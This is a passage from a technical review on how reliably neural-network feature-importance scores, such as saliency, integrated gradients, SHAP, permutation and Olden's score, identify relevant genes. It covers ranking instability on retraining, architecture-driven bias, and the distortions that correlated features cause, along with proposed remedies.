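| Passemiers and colleagues, XOR | 2–2,048 | 1,000 | 0.002–2 | one pair that fully determines the label | 55–58% on average |
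| Reynolds and Pan, additive | 553,000 | about 300,000 | about 2 | 100 weak separate effects | 100% in the top 1% |
| Reynolds and Pan, interacting | 553,000 | about 300,000 | about 2 | 50 weak pairs | about 20% in the top 1% |

Sample size matters more than the ratio p/n suggests. In the linear model of the previous section, a feature had to explain about 2·ln(p)/n of the variation to stand out from chance correlations. The two benchmarks had the same p/n, but the height study had hundreds of times as many samples, while its ln(p) was less than twice as large. Its threshold was therefore about 0.01%, compared with 42% for the liver data. The weakest additive variant in the height study explained 0.03%, which is above that threshold.

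The type of effect explains much of the remaining difference. Training moves the weights on an additive variant in a consistent direction from the start. It does this for an XOR feature only after the network has begun to use the other feature in its pair, so the network may fit the decoys first. Raskutti and colleagues saw a related failure with only 18 features and 500 samples. LOCO can in principle detect features that act only through interactions, but it missed them because its underlying models had not learned the interactions accurately.

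These benchmarks give a laboratory with 50 patients little reason to trust its feature ranking. Perfect recovery occurred either with ten or more samples per feature or with hundreds of thousands of people. Random forests and LassoNet still outperformed the post-hoc scores when Passemiers and colleagues reduced the number of samples to 500 and 250. Poor accuracy on new patients strongly suggests that the ranking is unreliable, but good accuracy is weak evidence that the whole ranking is right, because it can come from a few strong features.

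### Newer tests with more features than samples

Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2026) used data closer to the high-dimensional case in *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*. They took the real genotypes of 9,139 people at 290,522 positions, about 32 features per sample, and simulated a disease that depended on 100 or 1,000 of those positions. Half of these variants had dominant or recessive effects, and half acted in groups of two or three. In the noisiest simulations, genetics accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

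Yelmen and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds and favoured variants that scored highly in several of them. Integrated gradients produced fewer false positives than saliency or permutation. They were also more precise than conventional linear tests in most settings, though they usually found fewer true signals than logistic regression. Every method missed most of the causal variants, partly because the stricter cutoff kept only about 29 variants. Even if all 29 were causal, 971 of 1,000 causal variants would be missed.

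Yelmen and colleagues defined a correct choice generously. They accepted any signal within 100,000 DNA letters of a causal variant, or about 20 measured positions on either side, because neighbouring variants are often inherited together. A randomly chosen position would count as correct about 1.4% of the time with 100 causal variants and about 13% of the time with 1,000, so the same precision is less impressive with 1,000.

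Integrated gradients did better than saliency here but worse in the height study, and the baseline may explain the difference. Yelmen and colleagues used a baseline with one copy of each version at every position. If the rare version makes up 5% of copies, about 90% of people differ from this baseline, so most people contribute to the variant's score. Only about 10% differ from the most-common-genotype baseline of Reynolds and Pan. Yelmen and colleagues chose their baseline after preliminary tests in which it gave more true positives and fewer false positives. Saliency has no baseline to choose, so the comparison may favour integrated gradients.

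Pretraining is another way to avoid fitting millions of weights to a few patients. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) trained TabPFN further on artificial datasets with 40 to 400 samples and up to 8,000 features. The resulting model's attention scores, which measure how strongly the network links each feature to the label, recovered planted features about as well as a random forest. On real breast-cancer data, nine of the ten highest-scoring genes had published links to breast cancer. This is suggestive, but researchers have studied cancer genes so heavily that the count needs comparing with the same literature search for randomly chosen genes. For low-grade glioma, a brain tumour, only one of the top ten had a direct link.

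Recent benchmarks don't always address the shortage of samples. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, tests scores on artificial data with 20 features and 5,000 samples.

### Olden's score is missing from these benchmarks

None of these benchmarks includes Olden's or Garson's score. The evidence for Olden's score still comes mainly from simulations like those of Olden, Joy and Death in 2004. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) describes weight-based measures as unlikely to work well in deeper networks.

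A small network shows what could go wrong on the XOR test. Shift both features so that they are centred on zero, and let

f = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) − relu(x1 + x2) − relu(−x1 − x2)

The output is positive when x1 and x2 have opposite signs and negative when they have the same sign, so this network solves XOR. The path products are 1, −1, −1 and 1 for x1, and −1, 1, −1 and 1 for x2. Olden's score is the sum of these products, so it is 0 for both true features, and any decoy with a small leftover weight could outrank them. If x1 and x2 are both uniform between −1 and 1, the mean absolute slope is 1 for each, so saliency would detect them.

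A trained network is unlikely to cancel this exactly, and there is no reason to expect cancellation when effects are additive. Olden's score might therefore do reasonably well on the additive variants in the height study and badly on XOR, but nobody has reported either test.

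## How much the ranking changes on retraining

Researchers can measure how stable a ranking is on any dataset, even if nobody knows which features are the right ones. If two training runs give different rankings, at most one ranking can be right about the biology.

### Three measures of agreement

The Jaccard index compares two lists of top-ranked genes, A and B. It is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

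J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index ranges from 0 for lists with no genes in common to 1 for identical lists. If two lists of k genes share s genes, J = s/(2k − s). Two top-100 lists that share 50 genes therefore have an index of 50/150, or about 0.33.

Spearman correlation compares the whole ranking. If d_j is the difference between gene j's two ranks and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ_j d_j² / (p·(p² − 1))

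Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Pearson correlation compares the scores instead of the ranks, so a few very large scores can dominate it.

The relative standard deviation describes one gene across several retrained networks. It divides the standard deviation of the gene's score by the average score:

RSD_j = σ_j / μ_j

These measures can flatly contradict one another. Two artificial cases with 22,284 genes show how far apart the Jaccard index and Spearman correlation can be:

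| Difference between the two rankings | Jaccard, top 100 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Same top 100, all other genes in random order | 1 | 0.01 |
| Genes 1–100 swap places with genes 101–200 | 0 | 0.999999 |

The top 100 genes make up less than half a percent of the ranking, so they hardly affect the Spearman correlation. The Jaccard index is more useful to a laboratory that can test 100 genes. The two measures differed widely in Suwa and colleagues' XOR data, where every method put the two true features on top in every round. The Jaccard index was 1, but the Spearman correlation was close to 0 because the 48 irrelevant features kept changing places.

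A low relative standard deviation doesn't guarantee a stable order either. In the earlier example of randomly varying local scores in 50 patients, an irrelevant gene's mean absolute score is about 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across networks, so its relative standard deviation is only 0.11. The order of thousands of such genes would still be arbitrary. Conversely, if one network's scores are all twice another's, the rankings are identical but every gene has a relative standard deviation of 0.33.

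### Forty-eight liver samples

Suwa and colleagues used 15-fold cross-validation on the liver data, which has 48 samples and 22,284 genes. They divided the samples into 15 groups and repeated the analysis 15 times, leaving out a different group each time. Any two training sets share 13 of their 14 groups, or about 93% of their samples. The table gives the average agreement between rounds, with the Jaccard index also converted into an approximate number of shared genes.

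| Method | Jaccard, top 100 | Shared genes | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.263 | 42 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.226 | 37 | 0.647 | 0.728 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.263 | 42 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Ablation | 0.261 | 41 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.122 | 22 | 0.599 | 0.666 |
| Trainable layer, added after training | 0.472 | 64 | 0.090 | 0.832 |
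| Trainable layer, trained with the network | 0.174 | 30 | 0.017 | 0.454 |

Exchanging about three samples replaced more than half of the top 100 genes under integrated gradients, leaving 42 in common. This overlap is no evidence that any of the genes are related to the disease. If an analyst ranked independent genes by their correlation with the diagnosis, and none were related to it, two top-100 lists would still share about 55 genes. A gene that matches the diagnosis by chance in one training set will usually match it in the next, since 93% of the samples are the same. Two random lists would share only 0.45 genes (100²/22,284), but they are the wrong comparison because they don't account for the shared samples.

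Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and ablation give nearly identical results, probably because these networks are almost linear between the baseline and each sample. Gradient SHAP estimates a similar quantity from random draws, and sampling error is a likely reason for its smaller overlap.

The layer added after training has the most stable top 100, but the rest of its ranking has almost no stability. Its L1 penalty pushes most weights towards zero, where tiny differences decide the order. The few large weights keep the Pearson correlation high. The Jaccard index is the fairer measure here because nobody would use the order of genes 5,000 to 20,000.

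With more samples per feature, the lists are much more stable. On the artificial data with 3,000 samples and 100 features, DeepLIFT's top-30 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.976, so they were usually identical or differed by one feature. The Spearman correlation was 0.760, not much higher than the 0.649 for the liver data, even though the top of the ranking mostly changed on the liver data and hardly changed here. A collection of 5,172 emails described by 3,000 word counts fell in between. The networks identified spam with 97.6% accuracy, but the top-100 lists shared only about 55 to 65 words.

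### Perfect predictions from different genes

The top-ranked features can change on retraining even when accuracy is high. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (*RoSHAP*, 2026) split the Golub data, a standard set of gene-expression measurements for classifying cancer, into training and test samples in three different ways. All three resulting models classified the test samples perfectly, but their top genes differed substantially.

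Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, kept the data fixed and changed only the randomness in training. One dataset contained measurements of thousands of proteins and fewer metabolites (small molecules such as sugars) from 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza. They trained each network ten times and ranked the molecules by approximate Shapley values. Even the metabolites with the best average ranks moved between the top 1% and the middle of the ranking. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally ranked near the top, so a laboratory relying on one training run might have chosen them for follow-up.

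Claborne and colleagues also added up to 4,000 random features to the metabolite data. The more they added, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original one. They tried to compensate by resizing the hidden layers. This made the ranking more stable but reduced accuracy in a smaller network, and it made the ranking less stable in a larger one. Resizing the layers is therefore not a dependable way to control stability.

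Costa, Lima and Barbosa (2021), in *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, found that the connection-weight scores of Garson, Olden and Yoon were fairly stable on artificial datasets but considerably less stable on real ones. Costa's doctoral thesis, *Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão* (2021), describes the work as the first known attempt to measure the stability of such methods, which date from 1991. However, de Oña and Garrido had already shown in 2014 that Olden's score varied widely across their 50 networks.

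Stability also depends on which samples the analyst explains. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on thousands of matches from Europe's top leagues, using 17 features such as shots and tackles. Across five random seeds, the Shapley-based rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.909 on professional matches. On 17 matches of a university team, the correlation for the same networks fell to 0.231. The correlation for a random forest was about 0.99 on both. The networks had learned similar functions where training data was plentiful, but evidently differed more outside that range. A gene ranking computed for patients from a new hospital could become unstable in the same way.

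### Large datasets and a setting left on

In *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022) trained networks to recognise 82 types of normal and cancerous tissue, with a median accuracy above 97%. They had 27,417 samples, more than the number of genes (19,241). Some networks were fully connected, with one hidden layer of 128 units. Others were convolutional, a design for images that applies the same small filter at every position, so they had to arrange the genes on a 144 × 144 grid.

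For most methods, the top-100 lists from different networks had little in common. More surprisingly, the lists also changed when Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to the same trained network five times. Saliency is a derivative, so it should produce the same result every time.

The scores varied between runs because Zhao and colleagues left dropout on while computing them, according to their methods section. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of units, here a quarter, to zero at each step. Analysts normally switch it off once training ends. With it on, every run scored a different random part of the network. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores also varied because their baselines were randomly generated expression profiles.

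The variation within one network therefore comes from these settings, not from saliency itself. This is also why averaging repeated calculations, with no added noise, made most methods more reproducible. An analyst who switches dropout off and fixes the baseline doesn't need the repeats. The differences between networks are harder to remove, although dropout probably exaggerated those too.

For their large study of height, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks on the same genotypes. Across the networks, half of all variants had scores with a relative standard deviation above 0.38 for saliency and above 0.46 for integrated gradients. If two variants had average scores of 1 and 1.2, each with a relative standard deviation of 0.4, and their scores varied independently and normally between networks, about 37% of networks would rank them in the wrong order. With average scores of 1 and 2, about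 13% would.

These medians cover more than half a million variants, most of which probably matter little, so they don't show how stable the top of the ranking is. The comparison between methods also depends on the measure. Saliency was the most stable in relative terms but the least stable in absolute units, with variability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ against 0.4–0.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the other methods in a supplementary table. Saliency doesn't multiply the slope by the distance from a baseline, so its scores are on a different scale and absolute comparisons mean little.

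Reynolds and Pan's figures leave some doubt about their conclusion that stability depends more on the scoring method than on the depth of the network. The median for integrated gradients was 0.46 with three hidden layers and about 0.34 with two, a larger difference than between any two methods at three layers. However, the two-layer result comes from five networks rather than ten.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports rankings that look steadier, in data on the response to interferon beta, an immune signal. With positions in the ranking scaled from 0 to 1, a gene's position under integrated gradients typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across seeds, well below the 0.278 that unrelated rankings would give. But in a ranking of 20,000 genes, 0.1 is 2,000 places, so the top 100 could still change a great deal unless the top genes move much less than the typical gene.

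### Stability that comes from the architecture

A ranking can also be stable for reasons unrelated to the disease. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, studied this in P-NET, a network that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units stand for genes and biological pathways, and two units are connected only if they are already known to be related. P-NET uses DeepLIFT to score these hidden units rather than the inputs.

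Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times on the same 1,013 patients with different seeds. Accuracy and many of the scores were similar each time, but in two layers the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. In DTox, a similar network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, the correlation between two replicates' scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

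They then shuffled the patients' labels, so that P-NET had nothing real to learn, and retrained it many times. Its predictions were no better than guessing, yet the scores were still reproducible from one training to the next and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels. In another control, they changed the inputs so that each one predicted the label perfectly, which made them all equally informative. Some hidden units still scored consistently higher than others, and the correlation with the scores from the real data was 0.25.

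A network's connections alone can produce similar rankings after each retraining. Suppose one hidden unit receives signals from 100 genes and another from a single gene. If the genes are independent and standardised and all weights have a typical size of 1, the typical size of the weighted sum is √100 = 10 for the first unit and 1 for the second. With similar output weights, the first unit contributes about ten times as much to the output, so it will outrank the second after almost every retraining, whether the labels are real or random. In P-NET, a unit's score was strongly correlated with the number of units whose signals could reach it, directly or through other units. P-NET already adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections, but this did not remove the bias.

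Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected for it by subtracting each unit's average score under shuffled labels. The androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, scored well above its shuffled average, while TP53, which is linked to many cancers and pathways, scored below its shuffled average. They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers were 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They take the drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, but subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations.

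A convolutional network can be biased by a gene's position on the input grid, unlike a fully connected network, in which every gene has the same connections. If a 5 × 5 filter slides across the grid without extending past the edge, it covers a gene in the middle 25 times and a gene in the corner once. Zhao and colleagues found that rearranging the genes on the grid barely affected accuracy but greatly reduced the overlap between top-100 lists, as such a bias would.

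The input data can have a similar effect in any architecture. In Zhao and colleagues' fully connected networks, nearly half of the 100 genes that methods such as DeepLIFT ranked highest for liver were also among the 100 most highly expressed. Some of these genes may well be characteristic of liver, but a score that multiplies by expression would favour them even if they were not.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

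The usual remedy is to train many networks and average each gene's score. If the random part of a score has a standard deviation of σ and is independent between networks, averaging over M networks reduces it to σ/√M. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of networks needed to put two features in the right order:

M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the two features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between networks. The factor 2.71 is 1.645², which corresponds to a 5% chance of the wrong order. For the two variants with average scores of 1 and 1.2, the formula gives 27 networks, and for averages of 1 and 1.05 it gives about 365. If two features are interchangeable, Δ is 0 and no number of networks will separate them, so the correct result is a tie. Caraker and colleagues describe such ties as the tradeoff for a stable ranking.

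Averaging worked well for the fully connected networks of Zhao and colleagues. For most methods, the Spearman correlation between two averaged rankings rose above 0.9, and more than 90% of the top 100 genes were the same. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because they drew the networks for every average from a single pool of 60, so two averages of 20 networks would have about seven networks in common.

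The averaged lists were stable, but they did not agree on which genes matter. Those from the convolutional networks had no overlap with those from the fully connected ones, although both kinds of network were about equally accurate. They didn't even overlap with the lists from the same convolutional networks before averaging. The scoring method mattered too:

| Networks and method, after averaging | Top 100 genes for liver |
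|---|---|
| Fully connected, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients | about 70% especially active in liver |
| Fully connected, saliency | under 10% especially active in liver; mostly the same genes as for other tissues |
| Convolutional, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients | under 10% especially active in liver; no common biological function |

Stability alone isn't enough to choose between these lists. Zhao and colleagues prefer the first because it fits what biologists already know about the tissues. That criterion is reasonable for liver but helps little with a disease whose genes are unknown.

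Averaging over seeds removes leftover starting weights but preserves chance patterns in the training data. In the earlier linear example with 100 patients and 10,000 genes, the irrelevant genes' weights have a correlation of only about 0.05 between two single networks, but about 0.71 between two averages of 50 networks each. The ranking of the irrelevant genes is much more stable after averaging, but it now reflects chance correlations in these 100 patients.

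Retraining on different patients as well as with a different seed is a stricter test of the ranking. One way to vary the patients is the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size from the existing patients with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% are left out. Xiang and colleagues refit the model on many bootstrap samples and favour features whose scores are large, rarely zero and steady. They tested this on artificial data with 600 samples and 1,000 features, using boosted decision trees instead of a neural network. The strongest true feature scored zero in a single fit but ranked second with ten bootstrap fits.

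But bootstrap samples still come from the same patients. For an irrelevant gene, the table shows the approximate correlation between its chance associations with the outcome in two training sets:

| What changes between the two trainings | Correlation of chance associations |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 1 |
| The group left out, in 15-fold cross-validation | 0.93 |
| The bootstrap sample | 0.5 |
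| All the patients | 0 |

Two networks trained on some of the same patients can produce similar rankings because they learned the same chance patterns. Only training sets with no patients in common rule this out. But splitting 48 samples between two networks leaves 24 for each, so the rankings may disagree because each network has too little data. Even a ranking that reappears in entirely new patients could come from the architecture, as P-NET's scores did when the labels were shuffled.

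## What correlated features do to the scores

Cells switch on sets of genes together, so many expression levels are correlated, and a network can use one of them in place of another with almost no loss of accuracy. This is one reason rankings change when a network is retrained. It also isn't obvious what score a gene should get when another gene carries the same information, and averaging over networks can't solve that problem.

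### Marginal and conditional importance

A feature's marginal importance is how well it predicts the outcome on its own. Its conditional importance, which LOCO estimates, is the predictive value described earlier: how much the feature adds to a prediction that already uses all the others. For squared error, the definitions are

marginal: Var(y) − E[Var(y | x_j)]

conditional: E[Var(y | x₋ⱼ)] − E[Var(y | x)]

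Here Var(y | …) is the variation left in the outcome once the features after the bar are known, and x₋ⱼ is all features except j.

Suppose tumour growth is x1 + x2 plus noise, and the two standardised genes have a correlation of ρ. Each gene then has a marginal importance of (1 + ρ)² and a conditional importance of 1 − ρ²:

| Correlation | Marginal importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
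| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.02 |

The genes have the same effect on growth in every row. As their correlation rises, each gene alone predicts growth better, because it also carries information about the other, but it adds less when the other is already known. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) notes that two highly correlated features both get a conditional importance of 0 because of how conditional importance is defined, not how it is estimated.

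Marginal importance, which scores each feature on its own, can make an irrelevant feature look important or a relevant one look irrelevant. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives an example of the second error. Two genes, x1 and x2, are each either on (1) or off (0) and agree in 80% of patients. The outcome is 5·x1 − 3·x2. When x2 is off, x1 is on in 20% of patients, so the average outcome is 5 · 0.2 = 1. When x2 is on, x1 is on in 80% of patients, so the average is 5 · 0.8 − 3 = 1. On its own, x2 therefore looks irrelevant, although switching it on lowers the outcome by 3 if x1 stays the same.

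They also simulated an outcome equal to x1 + x2 plus noise, in which the two true features had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with each of three irrelevant features. A random forest trained on 1,000 samples gave the irrelevant features the highest scores because each has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for each true feature. In the earlier linear model with far more genes than patients, the weights are roughly proportional to each gene's correlation with the outcome, so that model would also tend to rank the irrelevant genes first.

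### Ten near-identical genes

Suppose ten genes have correlations of 0.99 with one another, and growth equals their average plus 0.2 times an unrelated eleventh gene plus noise. Together the ten genes have an effect of 1, five times that of the eleventh.

In a linear network, any ten weights on the copies that add up to 1 give almost the same predictions, so weight decay determines how the weight is divided. The penalty is 1² = 1 if one gene has all the weight, but only 10 · 0.1² = 0.1 if the weight is spread evenly. Each of the ten therefore gets a weight of about 0.1 and ranks below the lone gene, which has a weight of 0.2. With m copies, each gets 1/m, so they rank below the lone gene when there are more than five.

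Plain gradient descent from small starting weights produces the same even split, because the weights on near-identical readings receive near-identical updates. With larger starting weights, what remains of them after training determines which copy ranks first. An L1 penalty is the same however the network divides a weight among exact copies, so a sparse network may keep only one or two of the ten, and a network trained on slightly different patients may keep different ones.

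For the network with evenly split weights, the scores are:

| Score | Each of the ten genes | Lone gene |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Shapley values of accuracy | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Olden, saliency | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Garson | 8% | 17% |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values of the output (mean absolute) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Permutation importance | 0.02 | 0.08 |
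| Conditional importance | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Weight and gradient scores follow how the model's weights are split among the ten correlated genes. Permutation importance squares each gene's share, so a gene with a tenth of the effect gets a hundredth of the score. Conditional importance is close to zero for each of the ten because the other nine can replace it. Shapley values of accuracy divide up the explained variance, which is about 1 for the ten genes together and 0.04 for the lone gene, so each of the ten gets about 0.1 and ranks above the lone gene.

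Shapley values of the output depend on how the analyst fills in absent features. Suppose ten genes are almost perfectly correlated and the network uses only one of them. If the analyst fills in each absent gene independently of the others, the gene the network uses gets all the credit. If the analyst fills them in from patients with similar values for the known genes, each of the ten gets about a tenth, because any one of them nearly determines the output.

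Correlated features also share credit in trained networks. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN on 512 features, two of them informative, and replaced up to 128 of the others with nonlinear transformations of those two. Accuracy stayed high, but the transformed features competed with the originals for the network's attention and had higher SHAP values than the random features. Weaker correlations can also make feature selection harder. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposed two selection methods and tested them in simulations with 2,000 features and 2,500 samples. Both became less accurate as the correlation between neighbouring features rose from 0 to 0.5, while LassoNet remained nearly perfect in one simulated setting.

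### Shuffling creates patients who could not exist

Permutation importance also creates unrealistic data when features are correlated. Shuffling one of two correlated genes matches high readings of one with low readings of the other, which rarely occur together in real patients. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to shuffling pregnancy status in data that also record sex, so that the model has to make predictions for pregnant men.

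If the two genes' readings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them is typically three times as large after shuffling as before. About a third of the shuffled patients have a difference so large that fewer than three in 1,000 real patients would reach it.

The training data barely constrain the network's predictions for such patients. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, the functions x1 and 5·x1 − 4·x2 make the same prediction for every real patient. But the permutation importance of x1 is 2 for the first function and 50 for the second, while that of x2 is 0 and 32, respectively. A nonlinear network's predictions can also fluctuate unpredictably away from its training data. These fluctuations do not cancel, because squared error rises whether a prediction is too high or too low. If they are random with variance v, they add about v to the score.

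Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation affects importance scores using 2,000 samples with ten features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise, and x1 to x5 all had a coefficient of 1. They varied the correlation between x1 and x2 and kept the other features independent. When x1 and x2 were also independent, the scores from networks with 20 hidden units put the features in the correct order. When their correlation was 0.9, the scores from the networks and from random forests placed x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The scores from linear models stayed in the correct order. In a simpler test with one true feature and one correlated irrelevant feature, the outputs of 100 networks varied much more away from the data than near it.

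Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test and found less inflation. Their networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, and the permutation scores of x1 and x2 stayed close to 0.167, the value for independent features. They still counted these scores as too high, because the conditional importance, doubled to match the scale of permutation scores, falls to 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. That gap comes mostly from how importance is defined. A score of 0.167 correctly describes how strongly the function depends on x1, but not how much x1 adds once x2 is known.

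Calculating Shapley values by filling in features independently creates the same kind of impossible input. Borgonovo and colleagues give an extreme case from a linear regression with interactions on the Boston housing data. For one entry with a value of $8,800, the calculation included a predicted price of about minus $1 million, and the property-tax feature got a Shapley value of $448,000.

Saliency uses slopes at real data points, so it does not extrapolate in this way. Integrated gradients with the average patient as baseline also keeps the values of near-identical genes close to each other, because both genes move towards their averages at the same rate. But both methods still split credit between such genes.

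### Four remedies

Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle to plausible values:

1. Convert each feature to normal scores, which keep the order of its values but follow a normal distribution.
2. Predict feature j's normal scores from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the samples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original units.

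The new data provably have the same distribution as the real data if the normal scores of all the features jointly follow a normal distribution. On the ten-feature test, the networks' restricted scores nearly matched the true conditional importance. On the Boston data, a network's ordinary score for highway access was about 300% higher than its restricted score, though highway access and property tax ranked at the top on both scores.

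The second step fails when genes outnumber patients. With 50 patients and 20,000 genes, an ordinary regression predicts any gene perfectly from the rest. The errors are all zero, so shuffling them changes nothing and every gene scores zero. A penalised regression would leave some error, but its size would depend on the penalty.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a test for extrapolation but no correction. The test works only for random forests, which predict by averaging over the training samples that fall in the same leaves (the end points of the trees' branches) as the sample being predicted. The analyst adds a random decoy feature, trains the forest, shuffles each feature in turn, and measures how far the shuffled samples lie from the training samples in their leaves. If shuffling a feature moves samples significantly further away than shuffling the decoy does, that feature's permutation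 score is suspect.

The test clearly detected a correlated pair with eight features and 500 samples. But with 50 to 150 samples, it weakened as the number of features rose from 10 to 250, because one implausible reading barely changes the distance between two patients described by hundreds of genes. For a prostate-cancer dataset with 12,600 genes and 102 training samples, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 most variable genes and combined them into seven components before applying the test. Each component contains about 90 genes on average, so even a reliable score for a component leaves dozens of candidate genes.

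Fröhlich and colleagues change the training instead. To judge one feature, they give each sample the weight

w = P(x_j) / P(x_j | x₋ⱼ)

so that unusual combinations count for more and the feature becomes independent of the rest. Suppose two on-off genes are each on in half the patients and agree in 80% of them, and the outcome equals the first gene. Before weighting, the average outcome is 0.8 when the second gene is on and 0.2 when it is off. Patients whose genes agree get a weight of 0.625 and the others get 2.5, which makes both averages 0.5 and removes the second gene's apparent effect.

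The weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few patients carry much of the weight. In this example, 100 patients provide about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones. If the genes agreed in 99% of patients, that number would fall to about 4. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore limit the largest weights, which leaves some correlation in place.

For networks, each training step picks a feature with probability proportional to its current saliency, then draws samples according to that feature's weights. With 1,000 features and 50,000 samples, this weighting raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.970 to 0.983 for an outcome with interactions. The area is 1 when every true feature outranks every irrelevant one. Unweighted networks already scored at least 0.999 on the other two outcomes. Random forests sometimes gained much more, but the gains depended on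 sample size. In one test with 100 three-valued features, weighting raised the area from 0.417 to 0.999 with 5,000 samples and had no effect with 500.

MinShap, by Zheng and Raskutti, is designed to remove redundant features. It adds features to a model in many random orders, as in the Shapley value calculation, but scores each feature by its smallest improvement in accuracy instead of its average. In the earlier chain from X1 through X2 and X3 to the outcome, the improvements from X2 over the six orders are 1, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its minimum is 0 although its Shapley value is positive. Only X3 has a positive minimum, so MinShap keeps only X3.

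In tests with small networks, MinShap's selections were more stable than LOCO's on three of four simulated outcomes, with a Jaccard index of 0.99 against 0.73 on one of them. On the fourth, MinShap was less stable (0.57 against 0.94), although LOCO selected many irrelevant features. With 200 features and few samples, MinShap missed many of the relevant features. It would also reject all of a group of ten near-identical genes, since each adds almost nothing in any order where another copy comes before it.

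| Remedy | Largest number of features tested | Samples in that test | More features than samples in any test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permutation | 13, among the tests with a stated number | 506 | no |
| TRIP | 250 | 50–150 | yes, but the test became unreliable |
| Sample weighting | 1,000 | 50,000 | no |
| MinShap | 200 (10 with networks) | 200–500 (1,000 with networks) | no |

### Scoring groups of genes

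Since correlated genes can replace one another, an analyst can score them together. Shuffling all ten near-identical genes as a block, which keeps each patient's ten readings together, gives a permutation score of 1.98, compared with 0.08 for the lone gene. The ten separate scores add up to only 0.2 because they leave out the effect of the genes moving together. Hooker and Mentch point out that no combination of the single-feature scores they studied can recover this joint importance.

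Combining individual feature scores into a group score causes other problems. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* notes that a sum favours large groups, an average hides a few important members among many irrelevant ones, and a maximum reflects only one member. With a sum, for example, 100 independent genes with leftover weights of 0.01 have a total saliency of 1, the same as the ten genes, but their joint permutation score is only 0.02.

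When groups are correlated with one another, joint shuffling again creates impossible patients. In the same paper's test with 1,000 samples and ten groups of five features, ordinary joint shuffling of a network's inputs flagged too many irrelevant groups when the groups were strongly correlated. A conditional version, which shuffles only the part of a group that the other groups can't predict, kept the false-alarm rate at the intended 5%. A second test used 1,000 samples and 1,000 features in groups of 100, so neither test had more features than samples.

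A group score doesn't identify which members of the group matter. In the first test, a group counted as important if at least one of its five members affected the outcome, and in the second, if at least ten of its 100 members did. A laboratory with only the group score could run 90% of its experiments on irrelevant genes.

The scores also depend on how the genes are grouped. Known biological pathways are easy to interpret, but if the important genes are spread across all of them, every pathway will look important. Clustering genes by correlation doesn't require prior knowledge, but it may group unrelated genes together, especially in small samples. Among 20,000 independent genes measured in 50 patients, the most correlated of the 200 million pairs would have a correlation of about 0.7 by chance.

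### Why the data cannot separate a cause from its correlate

Even a perfect estimate of conditional importance does not identify causes. Take two genes, A and B, with a correlation of 0.8, and let growth equal A plus noise of variance 1. Three different mechanisms can produce exactly the same normally distributed data:

| Mechanism | Effect on growth of raising A by 1 | Effect on growth of raising B by 1 |
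|---|---|---|
| A drives both growth and B | 1 | 0 |
| B drives A, and A drives growth | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth drives A, and A drives B | 0 | 0 |

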